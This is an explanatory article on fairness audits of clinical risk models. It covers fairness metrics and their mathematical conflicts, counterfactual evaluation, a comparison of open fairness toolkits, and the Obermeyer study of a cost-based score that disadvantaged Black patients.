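# Fairness assessment toolkits for clinical machine learning: how the audits are done and whether they lead to fairer care

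## What a fairness audit of a clinical model measures

A clinical risk model uses a patient's records to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will have an event such as an unplanned return to hospital. Hospitals use these estimates to decide who gets a test, a treatment or extra support. Good average performance can hide poor performance for one group of patients. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely deployed algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than comparably ill White patients, because it used the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care (cited in Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026, *KAISEN*).

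A fairness audit is a planned assessment that looks for failures of this kind in one model, using specified data, for specified groups and a specified use. Auditors can use a toolkit, an open software package that computes fairness measures and sometimes also applies fixes.

### From a score to a phone call

A hospital might use a model to help reduce unplanned readmissions within 30 days of discharge. In the last days of each stay, the model estimates the probability that the patient will have such a readmission, called the score. The hospital picks a threshold, say 25%, and the software flags every patient whose score reaches it. A nurse then phones each flagged patient in the week after discharge.

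In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds, not to maximize some statistic. By their reasoning, a hospital that sets a threshold of 25% judges it acceptable to make up to three calls to patients who would have stayed well for each call to a patient who would have come back.

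Suppose the hospital first runs the model without acting on its scores, then counts what happened to 1,000 patients in each of two groups. The figures are invented. To keep the arithmetic short, the model gives only two scores, 60% and 10%, and flags the patients who score 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and returned (true positives, TP) | 240 | 120 |
| Flagged but did not return (false positives, FP) | 160 | 80 |
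| Not flagged but returned (false negatives, FN) | 60 | 80 |
| Not flagged and did not return (true negatives, TN) | 540 | 720 |

Statisticians call this a confusion table. The basic fairness measures are all ratios of its cells:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who returned) | (TP + FN) / all | 30% | 20% |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / all | 40% | 20% |
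| True positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 60% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 22.9% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 78% | 84% |

Each of the common fairness conditions requires one or more of these rows to match across groups. Demographic parity requires equal flag rates, which here differ by 20 percentage points. Equalized odds requires both the TPR and the FPR to be equal, while equal opportunity requires only the TPR to be equal. This model fails both. It satisfies predictive parity, which requires equal PPVs, because a flag is correct 60% of the time in either group.

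Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and its weaker form, equal opportunity, because they thought demographic parity was badly flawed. A hospital could satisfy demographic parity by flagging 300 patients in each group, choosing them carefully in group A and at random in group B. A perfect model would fail demographic parity because it would flag only the patients who later returned, 300 in group A and 200 in group B.

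The choice of measure can reverse an audit's conclusion. Accuracy is higher for group B than for group A, 84% against 78%, although the model misses twice as large a share of group B's returning patients. Most of group B never returned, and accuracy counts each of those patients as a success if the model did not flag them. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Galal and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 clinical studies and found that four had used accuracy to look for racial bias and nine had relied on a single measure.

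The abbreviation "EOD" has two meanings. Roy and colleagues use it for equalized odds difference, the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. *FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026), which describes a clinical toolkit of the same name, uses it for equal opportunity difference, the gap in true positive rate alone. Reviews can also mislead readers about what a metric measures. *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates demographic parity with two groups that develop sepsis at equal rates, but demographic parity compares how often the model issues alerts for each group.

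Two further measures describe the score itself and do not depend on a threshold. Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and the observed frequency of the outcome. The invented model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, since 60% of the patients who scored 60% returned, as did 10% of those who scored 10%. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. The model's AUROC is 0.79 in group A and 0.75 in group B. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though no patient would then reach the threshold.

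### Why the conditions conflict

The invented model has a calibrated score and equal PPVs, and still fails on error rates. This is no accident of the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the cells of the table tie these quantities together. Write p for the base rate. Among N patients, pN have the outcome, and the model correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones, which is two thirds of a flag when the PPV is 60%. Dividing the incorrect flags by the (1 − p)N patients without the outcome gives

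FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The FPR is 22.9% for group A (0.429 × 0.667 × 0.80) and 10% for group B (0.25 × 0.667 × 0.60). If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their FPRs cannot match. Chouldechova derived the equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. Critics of the score were correct that its error rates differed between groups, and its developer was correct that its predictive values were equal.

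Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result that needs no threshold. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of patients in it who have the outcome: 300 in group A, 200 in group B. Now suppose that the average score of patients who return, y, is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of patients who do not, x. Then

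700x + 300y = 300

800x + 200y = 200

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the model predicts perfectly. In the invented data, returning patients have an average score of 50% in group A and 40% in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. A group's flag rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If group B had group A's error rates, the model would flag 34.3% of group B against 40% of group A. The two flag rates could match only if the TPR equaled the FPR, so patients who will return would be no more likely to be flagged than those who won't. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concludes that, with unequal base rates, meeting both conditions amounts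 to random selection.

These theorems don't justify any particular gap between groups, because they only rule out closing all the gaps at once. If a better model raised group B's TPR to 80% and kept its PPV at 60%, the equation would give an FPR of 13.3%, still below group A's 22.9%. The hospital would need better information about group B's patients, but it could close the gap in missed cases and accept the remaining gap in FPR.

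Someone therefore has to decide which gap matters, based on what happens after a patient is flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal FNRs may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal FPRs for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a score that a physician compares with a single threshold. For readmission, Roy and colleagues give priority to missed cases. A missed patient goes home without support, while a needless flag mostly uses up staff time. On that view, the 20-point TPR gap is the important finding about the invented model, and its equal PPVs do little to offset it.

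Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that a model can pass any finite checklist of fairness criteria and still fail some other criterion, even when base rates are equal, so adding more measures does not remove the need to choose among them. Each criterion compares an average between the groups, and finitely many averages can agree while the underlying distributions differ. However, the paper counts any difference between the groups' data as residual unfairness, including differences that no clinician would object to. The result is a good reason not to treat a passed checklist as proof that a model is fair, but it does not show that every model that passes one harms somebody.

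### What "counterfactual" refers to

Every measure so far is observational, meaning that auditors compute it from recorded predictions and outcomes without causal assumptions. These measures work for a silent run, in which staff don't act on the predictions, but become less reliable once nurses start making calls based on the predictions, because those calls can change the outcomes.

Suppose the calls prevent half of the returns among flagged patients in group A and none in group B, perhaps because the hospital has out-of-date phone numbers for group B. The model flags the same people as before, but 120 patients in group A who would have come back now stay at home and count as false positives in the records. Group A's recorded TPR drops from 80% to 120/180, or 66.7%, while group B's stays at 60%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to under 7, although the model is no better and group A has received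 all the benefit of the calls. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, warn that an audit that ignores treatment can make a discriminatory model look fair.

Their remedy is to replace the recorded outcome with the outcome that would have occurred without treatment. The counterfactual false negative rate is the share of patients the model failed to flag among those who would have returned if nobody had called them. In the example, it is still 20% for group A and 40% for group B. Auditors can't observe the untreated outcome for patients who were called, so they have to estimate it using assumptions about how staff chose whom to treat. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) found that methods that even out a measure based on recorded outcomes can widen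 the gap between groups in its counterfactual version.

This is a treatment counterfactual. "Counterfactual" can also refer to what the model would have predicted had the patient belonged to another group. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a predictor fair if its predictions for a person would be the same in that case. Testing this requires a causal model of how group membership shapes the rest of the record. Changing only the race field and rerunning the model is not enough, because a patient of a different race might also have had a different neighbourhood, insurer and history of care. Wastvedt and colleagues avoid group-membership counterfactuals, partly because the causal assumptions are hard to establish for socially constructed categories such as race, and partly because a hospital deciding whom to treat needs to know the effect of treatment.

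A third operation, randomly shuffling group labels among patients, is often called counterfactual too, though it is not in either sense. An analyst shuffles the labels, recomputes the gap, and repeats this many times to produce a permutation reference, the spread of gaps that appear when the labels carry no information. The procedure of Wastvedt and colleagues leaves everything else in the data unchanged, including each patient's prediction. The shuffle can therefore help show whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, but not what the model would have predicted for a Black woman had she been a white man. Souligne and Subbian describe FairLogue's shuffling as "counterfactual group assignment", and when they applied the toolkit to two further models in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (2026), they called randomized membership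 a "counterfactual scenario". Readers of such results need to check which of these operations produced the number.

### Toolkit, audit and governance

To use FairLogue, for example, the user supplies a table of patients with the outcome, the predictors and at least two protected attributes, such as race and gender, then chooses a type of model and a threshold. The package combines the attributes into intersectional groups, such as Black women, trains the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. It then builds a confusion table for each group and returns the rates and gaps with charts. FairLogue does not repair the model. *FairSelect* (2026) presents a toolkit that lets users compare fixes at several stages of building a model.

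The gaps between groups would be the same whether the model's flag led to a phone call or to an operation. An audit also specifies which model and which patients are being assessed, what action follows a flag, which errors do harm, and how large a gap the auditors will tolerate. The auditors then have to interpret the result, which can be difficult. Roy and colleagues note that a clean result can mean that there is no disparity, that the diagnostic examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small for the test to detect anything, and that the printed output looks the same in all three cases. They tested this on synthetic data with known disparities. When they gave their own diagnostic the wrong columns, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model was the source of the disparity, and it produced no warning.

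Governance is the people, duties and procedures that determine whether a hospital uses, changes or withdraws a model. Roy and colleagues leave the institution to decide which gaps are clinically unacceptable, and Van Calster and colleagues hold that good calibration and discrimination cannot by themselves justify using a model. In the running example, the audit can show that the model misses 40% of returning patients in group B and 20% in group A. Someone with authority over the discharge service must then decide whether the calls go ahead anyway, wait for a better model, or go ahead with extra outreach to group B.

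## Choosing a toolkit: what the open packages offer and how they are built

A hospital that wants to audit its readmission model can choose from more than a dozen open packages. General-purpose ones, such as AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas, come with examples from lending and criminal justice. Others are designed for clinical models, and most of those appeared in 2026. The packages do much of the same basic arithmetic, but they differ in what the user must supply, which extra checks they run, and whether they include methods for changing the model.

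### The modules and what passes between them

Most toolkits consist of modules, separate pieces of code that each use the output of an earlier one. Few packages contain all the modules described here, but the order is much the same across packages.

Data intake reads a table with one row per patient and passes on a cleaned version. For the readmission model, a row would hold the patient's score, whether the patient came back within 30 days, and attributes such as race, sex and insurance. Packages differ in how closely they inspect this table. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* (Alberola, Copado and colleagues, 2026) presents FADOP, a pipeline for yes-or-no clinical predictions. FADOP counts missing cells and duplicate rows and drops patients whose outcome is unknown. The team ran it on ACTG175, an HIV drug trial, to predict death within a year. It dropped 81 of the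 2,139 patients because their follow-up ended too early to show whether they survived the year.

Group construction labels each patient by one attribute ("Black") or a combination ("Black female"). The FairLogue toolkit of Souligne and Subbian can also drop groups smaller than a size the user sets, which makes the audit's figures more stable but leaves those groups out.

Next, the package needs a prediction for each patient. Some packages accept predictions from an existing model, and others train their own model on the table. A threshold then turns scores into flags.

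The metrics module takes the outcomes, flags and group labels, and returns rates and gaps. Packages may express a gap as a difference or a ratio. In the invented readmission data, the TPR was 80% in group A and 60% in group B, a difference of 20 percentage points. Aequitas divides each group's rate by a reference group's, so with group A as the reference, group B's ratio would be 0.75. The user can name the reference group, or have the package use the largest group or the group with the lowest value of each measure. With the lowest-value option, the reference for missed cases would be group A, at 20%, and group B's ratio would be 2.0, since its rate is 40%.

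An uncertainty module usually repeats the calculation on bootstrap samples, which are drawn at random, with replacement, from the same table of patients. It then reports the range of results as a confidence interval. The settings are worth checking, because an auditor who copies the example in Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* guide gets a 68% interval, about half as wide as the usual 95% one. The example draws 100 samples and uses the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles of the results as the interval's limits.

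Counterfactual checks estimate what would have happened without treatment, so the module also requires a column showing who got the treatment, as well as data on the characteristics that influenced that choice. It returns counterfactual error rates.

A mitigation module alters the data, the model or the scores, so the metrics have to be recalculated afterwards. Pre-processing methods change the training data, in-processing methods change the training itself, and post-processing methods change the scores or thresholds after training. The report module collects the results into tables, charts or a document.

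### What modularity gains and what it risks

Separate modules let a user replace one part and keep the rest. In Fairlearn, the user passes in any function that compares outcomes with predictions, and the package computes it for every group, so adding PPV to an audit takes one more line of code. Swapping models can be just as easy. Component 2 of FairLogue works mainly with logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, and Souligne and Subbian designed component 3 to accept any model compatible with scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine learning library.

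This only works if the modules share an interface. In *Aequitas Flow*, Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues (2024) criticize AIF360 and Fairlearn for making users adapt their code to each method. They found that one AIF360 class for repairing data lacked most of the functions it should have inherited, and that both packages left tasks such as splitting the data and tuning the model to outside software. Their own package, an extension of Aequitas, uses the same few commands for every fix and runs whole experiments from a configuration file. They are comparing competing packages with their own, but users can check the criticism against the code.

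Modularity also carries the risk that every module runs correctly but the audit measures the wrong thing. A metrics module will accept any column of zeros and ones as the outcome. Alberola and colleagues had to specify that their outcome in ACTG175 was death within a year, not a composite of treatment failure and disease progression. A toolkit would have reported gaps between groups equally clearly for either outcome.

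Leakage, which is harder to spot, occurs when the model's inputs include something that nobody could have known at the time of the prediction. If the readmission table had a field that clerks fill in only when a patient comes back, a model trained on it would look nearly perfect in every group, and the gaps between groups would shrink towards zero. FADOP flags columns whose names suggest they derive from the outcome, and columns with an unusually strong association with it. These flags are only hints. Whether a value was available in time depends on hospital routine, so somebody who knows the records has to confirm it.

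Whether a variable belongs in a model can also depend on the intended use. Alberola and colleagues kept the trial's treatment arm as a predictor because their analysis looked back at patients after randomization. They note that a tool for triage before treatment would have to leave it out. A table of error rates would not show that including it was a mistake.

The threshold is another setting that can be wrong without the user noticing. FairCareAI, a clinical package from a group at Rush University in Chicago, uses 50% unless the user changes it. For a rare outcome, a model may give hardly anyone a score that high, so it flags almost nobody in any group and the gaps between groups look small. FADOP instead uses the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which was 7% for ACTG175. At that threshold the model flagged 36.7% of the test patients,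 and about nine in ten of those flagged survived the year. Van Calster and colleagues argue against choosing a threshold by this kind of statistical rule, so even with the pipeline that has the most checks, the user still has to make a clinical decision about the threshold.

As a different kind of safeguard, FairCareAI will not start an audit until the user has named a main fairness measure and written a justification for it. Readers of the report can then judge whether the justification is good, which the software cannot do.

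### How the packages compare

The table below covers the three general packages and five clinical ones. The clinical ones are FairCareAI, FairLogue, FADOP, the toolkit in *FairSelect*, which compares fixes, and an R package that *clinicalfair* (Gao, 2026) describes as a tool for auditing existing models.

Among the measures in the table, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Expected calibration error is the average difference between predicted and observed risk, ignoring sign, across bands of predicted risk. Decision curve analysis measures clinical utility by crediting a model for each correct flag and subtracting a penalty for each false one. The risk threshold for flagging a patient sets the size of that penalty.

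At the 25% threshold in the readmission example, each needless call subtracts a third of the value that a useful call adds. Per 1,000 patients, the model scores 240 − 160/3 = 187 in group A and 120 − 80/3 = 93 in group B. Calling everyone would score 67 in group A and −67 in group B, so the model is worth using in both groups, even though it misses more of group B's returning patients. The scores of 187 and 93 are not directly comparable, because a perfect model would score 300 in group A and 200 in group B.

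In the table, a dash means that the package's documentation or paper lists no such feature.

| Package | Input needed | Metrics | Calibration and clinical utility | Intersectional groups | Confidence intervals | Counterfactual checks | Mitigation | Reports | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | Outcomes and predictions; training data for some fixes | Broad set, plus scikit-learn metrics | By adding a metric | Yes | – | – | Before, during and after training | – | 0.6.1, April 2024 |
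| Fairlearn | Outcomes and predictions; training data for some fixes | Any function of outcomes and predictions | By adding a metric | Yes | Bootstrap | – | Before, during and after training | Tables and charts | 0.14.0, June 2026 |
| Aequitas, including Aequitas Flow | Outcomes and scores; predictors for experiments | Rates from the confusion table, and their ratios | – | One attribute at a time | Significance tests; intervals when comparing fixes | – | Before, during and after training | Charts | 1.0.0, January 2024 |
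| Gao's clinicalfair | Output of an existing model | Demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity | Calibration gap | Yes | – | – | Thresholds only | Audit report | 0.1.0, April 2026 |
| FairCareAI | Predicted probabilities and outcomes | Error rates, flag rates, PPV, AUROC | Calibration, Brier score, decision curves | Yes, on request | Bootstrap | – | – | Web page, PDF, slides, model card | 0.3.0, July 2026 |
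| Souligne and Subbian's FairLogue | Patient table (component 1); probabilities and treatment (2); compatible model (3) | Demographic parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity, AUROC, accuracy | – | Yes | Bootstrap (2 and 3) | Treatment counterfactuals; permutation reference | – | Tables and charts | 2026 paper |
| *FairSelect* | Patient table with predictors | As FairLogue, plus F1 score | Brier score, expected calibration error | Yes | – | – | Twelve fixes, alone or combined | Comparison of versions | 2026 paper |
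| Alberola and colleagues' FADOP | Raw clinical dataset | Error rates, flag rates, accuracy, AUROC | Brier score, expected calibration error | Yes, with warnings for small groups | Bootstrap | – | Before, during and after training | Recommendation with supporting tables | September 2026 paper |

Three other packages offer some of the same functions. Souligne and Subbian describe Fairness Indicators and FairLens as tools for detecting and measuring bias. Fairness Indicators is part of the TensorFlow family of machine-learning software. Panigutti and colleagues introduced FairLens in 2021 for clinical decision support systems whose inner workings the auditor cannot see. The R package fairmodels provides tools to detect, chart and correct bias in models with a yes-or-no outcome.

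The clinical packages add most in the calibration and clinical utility column. Aequitas works entirely from the confusion table, so it cannot show whether a predicted risk of 30% means the same thing in two groups. AIF360 and Fairlearn can show this if the user knows which measure to add. FairCareAI includes calibration curves for each group as standard. But it lists its decision curve under overall performance, so comparing clinical utility between groups would take a separate run for each group.

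The general packages handle more kinds of outcome. According to Jesus and colleagues, AIF360 and Fairlearn also cover regression, meaning predictions of a quantity such as length of stay. FADOP handles only yes-or-no outcomes. The FairCareAI developers list regression and counterfactual fairness among the features they would like contributors to add, so FairLogue is the only package in the table with counterfactual checks.

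Several of the packages lack confidence intervals, and some smaller ones specialize in them. The R package *fairmetrics*, by Gao, Smith and colleagues, provides an interval for every metric, but only for attributes with two values. It could compare Black with White patients but not four combinations of race and gender at once. The Python package EquiBoots adds statistical tests of the differences between groups, as described in its *Bootstrap Estimate Evaluation* guide.

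Release dates vary widely. The *fairlearn* page on piwheels, an index of Python packages, lists three Fairlearn releases since December 2024, the latest on 7 June 2026. The last AIF360 release on piwheels' *aif360* page is from 8 April 2024, and Ecosyste.ms' *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)* entry lists 210 open issues and no change to the code for more than a year. Safety CLI's *Aequitas* page dates Aequitas 1.0.0 to 30 January 2024. An old release can still give correct results, because formulas such as the one for a true positive rate don't change. But it may stop working with newer versions of the software it depends on, with nobody available to fix it.

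The clinical packages, by contrast, are recent, and few people outside the teams that wrote them have had time to find their errors. The package clinicalfair is an early release (version 0.1.0) with one listed author. FairCareAI moved from version 0.2.7, which the FairSelect paper cites, to 0.3.0 within 2026. Auditors should therefore check features in the installed version rather than rely on published comparisons, including the table above.

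### Do the older packages handle combined groups?

Souligne and Subbian justify FairLogue partly by arguing that existing packages, such as AIF360, Aequitas and Fairlearn, do not natively support comparing groups on several attributes at once. According to the current documentation, this is true of only one of those three.

Fairlearn computes each chosen metric for every combination of the attributes a user supplies. Its *Intersecting Groups* guide demonstrates this on 18 made-up people in six combined groups of two to six people each. The overall TPR is 50%, but it is 0% in two of the groups and 100% in another. Figures from groups this small mostly reflect chance, and the developers strongly advise users to print the size of each group beside its result. A user can also name a control feature, such as a band of illness severity, and compare groups within each band. The developers urge caution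 because past discrimination may have influenced which band people fall into.

Intersectional analysis in open toolkits predates the FairLogue paper by more than two years. The release notes for Fairlearn *v0.10.0*, which came out in December 2023, list an example notebook on intersectionality in mental health care.

AIF360 has a function that computes any metric for every combination of the attributes it receives. In the documentation's example, which uses a German credit dataset, 55% of young women have a good credit rating, compared with 74% of older men. The function returns one value per group, so the user has to calculate the differences between groups.

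The criticism holds for Aequitas, whose documentation describes the groups it builds as "univariate", meaning that each is based on a single attribute. The package accepts any categorical column, so an auditor can get around this by joining race and sex into one column before loading the table, but the auditor has to know that this is necessary.

The FairSelect paper, which Souligne and Subbian wrote with Isabella Mixton-Garcia, more accurately describes support for intersectional groups as varying widely between packages. FairLogue still saves work because it prints single-attribute and combined results side by side without extra programming. Its counterfactual components are more distinctive.

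### FairLogue's three components

Users can run FairLogue's components separately. Component 1 trains a model on the user's table and reports the gaps in demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity, both for each attribute alone and for combinations of attributes. Component 2 is a Python translation of R code by Wastvedt and colleagues, for models that make predictions about patients who may receive a treatment. It uses predicted probabilities and data on who got the treatment to estimate counterfactual error rates, then compares the gaps between groups with gaps from shuffled data. Its main output is a table of u-values, which show how often the observed gap exceeds the shuffled one by more than a set tolerance. Component 3 does not use a treatment variable. It estimates error rates for each group, summarizes the differences between pairs of groups by their average, maximum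 and variance, and compares these summaries with those from shuffled labels. Souligne and Subbian call component 1 a "pre-processing" framework and component 2 a "post-processing" one, which may confuse readers who know these terms as names for methods of reducing bias.

### Auditing a model that the hospital did not build

Component 1 trains its own model, so if a hospital bought its readmission model from a vendor, the results would describe the newly trained model and not the vendor's.

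The two models could differ a great deal. The new one learns from the hospital's own patients, while the vendor may have trained its product elsewhere, on other predictors and with another method. The vendor's model might miss 40% of returning patients in group B while the substitute misses 25%, and the hospital would then approve the product based on the substitute's results. The hospital could also blame the vendor for a gap that only the substitute has. The same caution applies to FairSelect and FADOP, which also train their own models.

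FairCareAI works from a column of predicted probabilities and a column of outcomes, and doesn't need the model itself. To compare groups, it also needs at least one column of patient attributes. A hospital can export these from its records after a silent run, without seeing the vendor's code or list of predictors. All the computation runs on the hospital's own machines, so no patient data has to leave.

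To use FairCareAI, the hospital needs the vendor to supply the model's predictions as probabilities between 0 and 1. If the vendor's software shows staff only a yes-or-no flag, the hospital can still compute error rates with Fairlearn or Aequitas, which accept zeros and ones, but it cannot check calibration. It should also ask whether the vendor's training data included any of the hospital's own patients, because a model tends to perform better on cases it was trained on.

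A hospital can use an audit of this kind to establish that the vendor's model misses more patients in one group, but it cannot easily find out why because it cannot see the predictors that might account for the gap. It also cannot retrain the model, although it may be able to change the threshold, which is the one type of fix that clinicalfair offers.

### Which package for which job

FairCareAI is the natural starting point for a purchased model because it needs only the predictions and covers calibration and clinical utility as well as error rates. A team that works in R can use clinicalfair, though its documentation lists no confidence intervals. If staff already act on the model's flags, the team also needs something like FairLogue's component 2 and a reliable record of which patients received a call.

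A team developing its own model benefits more from Fairlearn, which fits into ordinary Python code and still gets regular releases. FADOP's questions about the outcome, the timing of each predictor and the size of each group are worth working through before training, even if the team never installs the tool. FairLogue's component 1 gives a quick first look at combined groups. Once the model is final, the team should export its predictions and audit them as it would a purchased model's, so that the results describe the version that will be used with patients.

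Researchers who want to compare bias fixes need a package that runs many versions of a model under the same conditions. Aequitas Flow does this with 15 methods and 11 ready-made datasets, and it tunes each model automatically, but it audits only one attribute at a time. FairSelect is better for groups defined by more than one attribute. It covers seven types of model and can chain fixes from different stages, though results vary considerably between combinations of fixes. The FairSelect paper counts 12 fixes but lists only 11, so it is worth checking the source code before planning a study around them.

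## Fixing the question before running the software

Any of these packages will run on a table of scores, outcomes and group labels. Before running one, auditors have to establish what action the score leads to and whether the recorded outcome fairly represents the need that action is meant to meet. They also have to define the groups, set the threshold, choose a main measure and decide how large a gap they will accept. A mistake about the outcome can make the other choices irrelevant. The best-documented example is a score that US health systems were already using.

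### A score that predicted money

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that helps health systems choose patients for high-risk care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers were applying such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

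The team used a large academic hospital's records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Each score came from the previous year's insurance claims, and the team compared it with the patient's health in the following year. They counted active chronic conditions and looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, hypertension, anemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

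The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict total medical spending, which it did well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending ranked them below White patients who were no sicker. The paper suggests several reasons for the lower spending, including transport problems, the demands of jobs and child care, and lower trust in the health system.

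To estimate the effect on enrollment, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's most quoted result, but the simulation used patients' actual illness counts, which aren't available when a model makes its predictions. A second experiment gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. The team trained three new models in the same way, changing only the outcome they predicted, and examined the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

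| Outcome used for training | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured | Black share of selected patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict reasonably well, and a developer could defend predicting any of these outcomes. But the choice of outcome can nearly double the share of places that go to Black patients.

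Doctors did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores, a difference that chance could easily explain. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. That figure comes from reanalyzing existing data, and the paper does not follow any patients who received care under a new score.

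### Why an audit against the recorded outcome misses this

An auditor who gave a toolkit the original score and the following year's costs would have found the score well calibrated for both races. The toolkit's measures either compare the score with the recorded costs or, like demographic parity, ignore outcomes, so none can show that costs understate one group's need. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) make the point generally in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. If the recorded outcome is biased, a model that predicts it accurately will misjudge the real outcome, and nobody can detect this from the recorded data without knowing how the bias works.

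The readmission model could have the same problem. Suppose the hospital records only readmissions to its own wards, and a tenth of group B's patients at each score are readmitted somewhere else. The hospital would count those patients as having stayed well.

| Group B | In the hospital's records | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Returned, of the 200 patients who scored 60% | 120 (60%) | 140 (70%) |
| Returned, of the 800 patients who scored 10% | 80 (10%) | 160 (20%) |
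| True positive rate | 60% | 46.7% |

The model looks perfectly calibrated in the records, although it understates every group B patient's risk by 10 percentage points. If all of group A's readmissions are in the records, the real gap in TPR is 33 points, not 20. More patients or narrower confidence intervals would not help, because the table would still lack the missing readmissions. The hospital would need a second source, such as insurance claims that cover other hospitals.

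Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they could measure patients' health from medical records. That measure has a weakness, since it relies on diagnoses of chronic conditions, which patients can get only if they see a doctor. If Black patients in the study were less likely to be diagnosed, the true difference in illness was larger than the one reported.

Auditors should write down what the action is meant to achieve and list the recorded outcomes that could represent that goal. They should then check the score against at least one outcome that the model was not trained on, preferably one that depends less on access to care. FairCareAI requires a justification only for the fairness measure, and none of its documented settings records why the outcome column is a good stand-in for need.

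### The decision and the threshold

A hospital can use one score for more than one decision. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the program automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who considered whether they would benefit. A patient wrongly placed between the two cut-offs could still be enrolled through the doctor, but one wrongly placed below the lower cut-off had neither route. Auditors can infer little about one threshold from results at the other, so they need results at both.

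These cut-offs are also percentiles, unlike the 25% risk threshold in the readmission example. A hospital that uses a risk threshold acts on everyone above it, however many there are. A percentile cut-off fixes the number of places, so giving a place to one patient means refusing another.

Staff shortages can turn the first kind of threshold into the second. The readmission model flags 600 of the 2,000 patients. If the nurses have time for only 300 calls and choose at random among those flagged, they will reach 40% of group A's returning patients and 30% of group B's. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10, but only because more patients in both groups go without a call. Auditors should therefore define a "flag" as whatever leads to the action, here a place on the call list rather than a score above 25%.

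### Defining the groups

Obermeyer and colleagues used the race that patients had reported to the hospital. They counted patients as Black if they identified as Black, even if they also gave another race, and as White only if they gave no other race or ethnicity. Another team could reasonably have put people with several races in a separate category and would have found somewhat different gaps. The study also compared only two groups, which Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge prevented intersectional analysis.

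Many hospital records are less reliable than this. A clerk may have guessed a patient's race, or software may have filled it in. Suppose one in five patients in each group of the readmission data is recorded in the other group, regardless of score or outcome. The recorded TPRs would be 77.1% and 65.5%, so a real gap of 20 points would appear as 11.6. Non-random errors could shrink or widen the gap.

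Merging categories can also hide a gap. Group B's TPR of 60% could be the average of two communities of equal size, one at 80%, like group A, and the other at 40%. An auditor can't see this difference if the records list both communities as "Other".

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed guidance on these problems, in 29 recommendations from the international program STANDING Together. The program used a Delphi process, in which participants vote on draft items over several rounds, with revisions in between. The process began with 194 participants from 25 countries and ended with a two-day meeting of 26 people.

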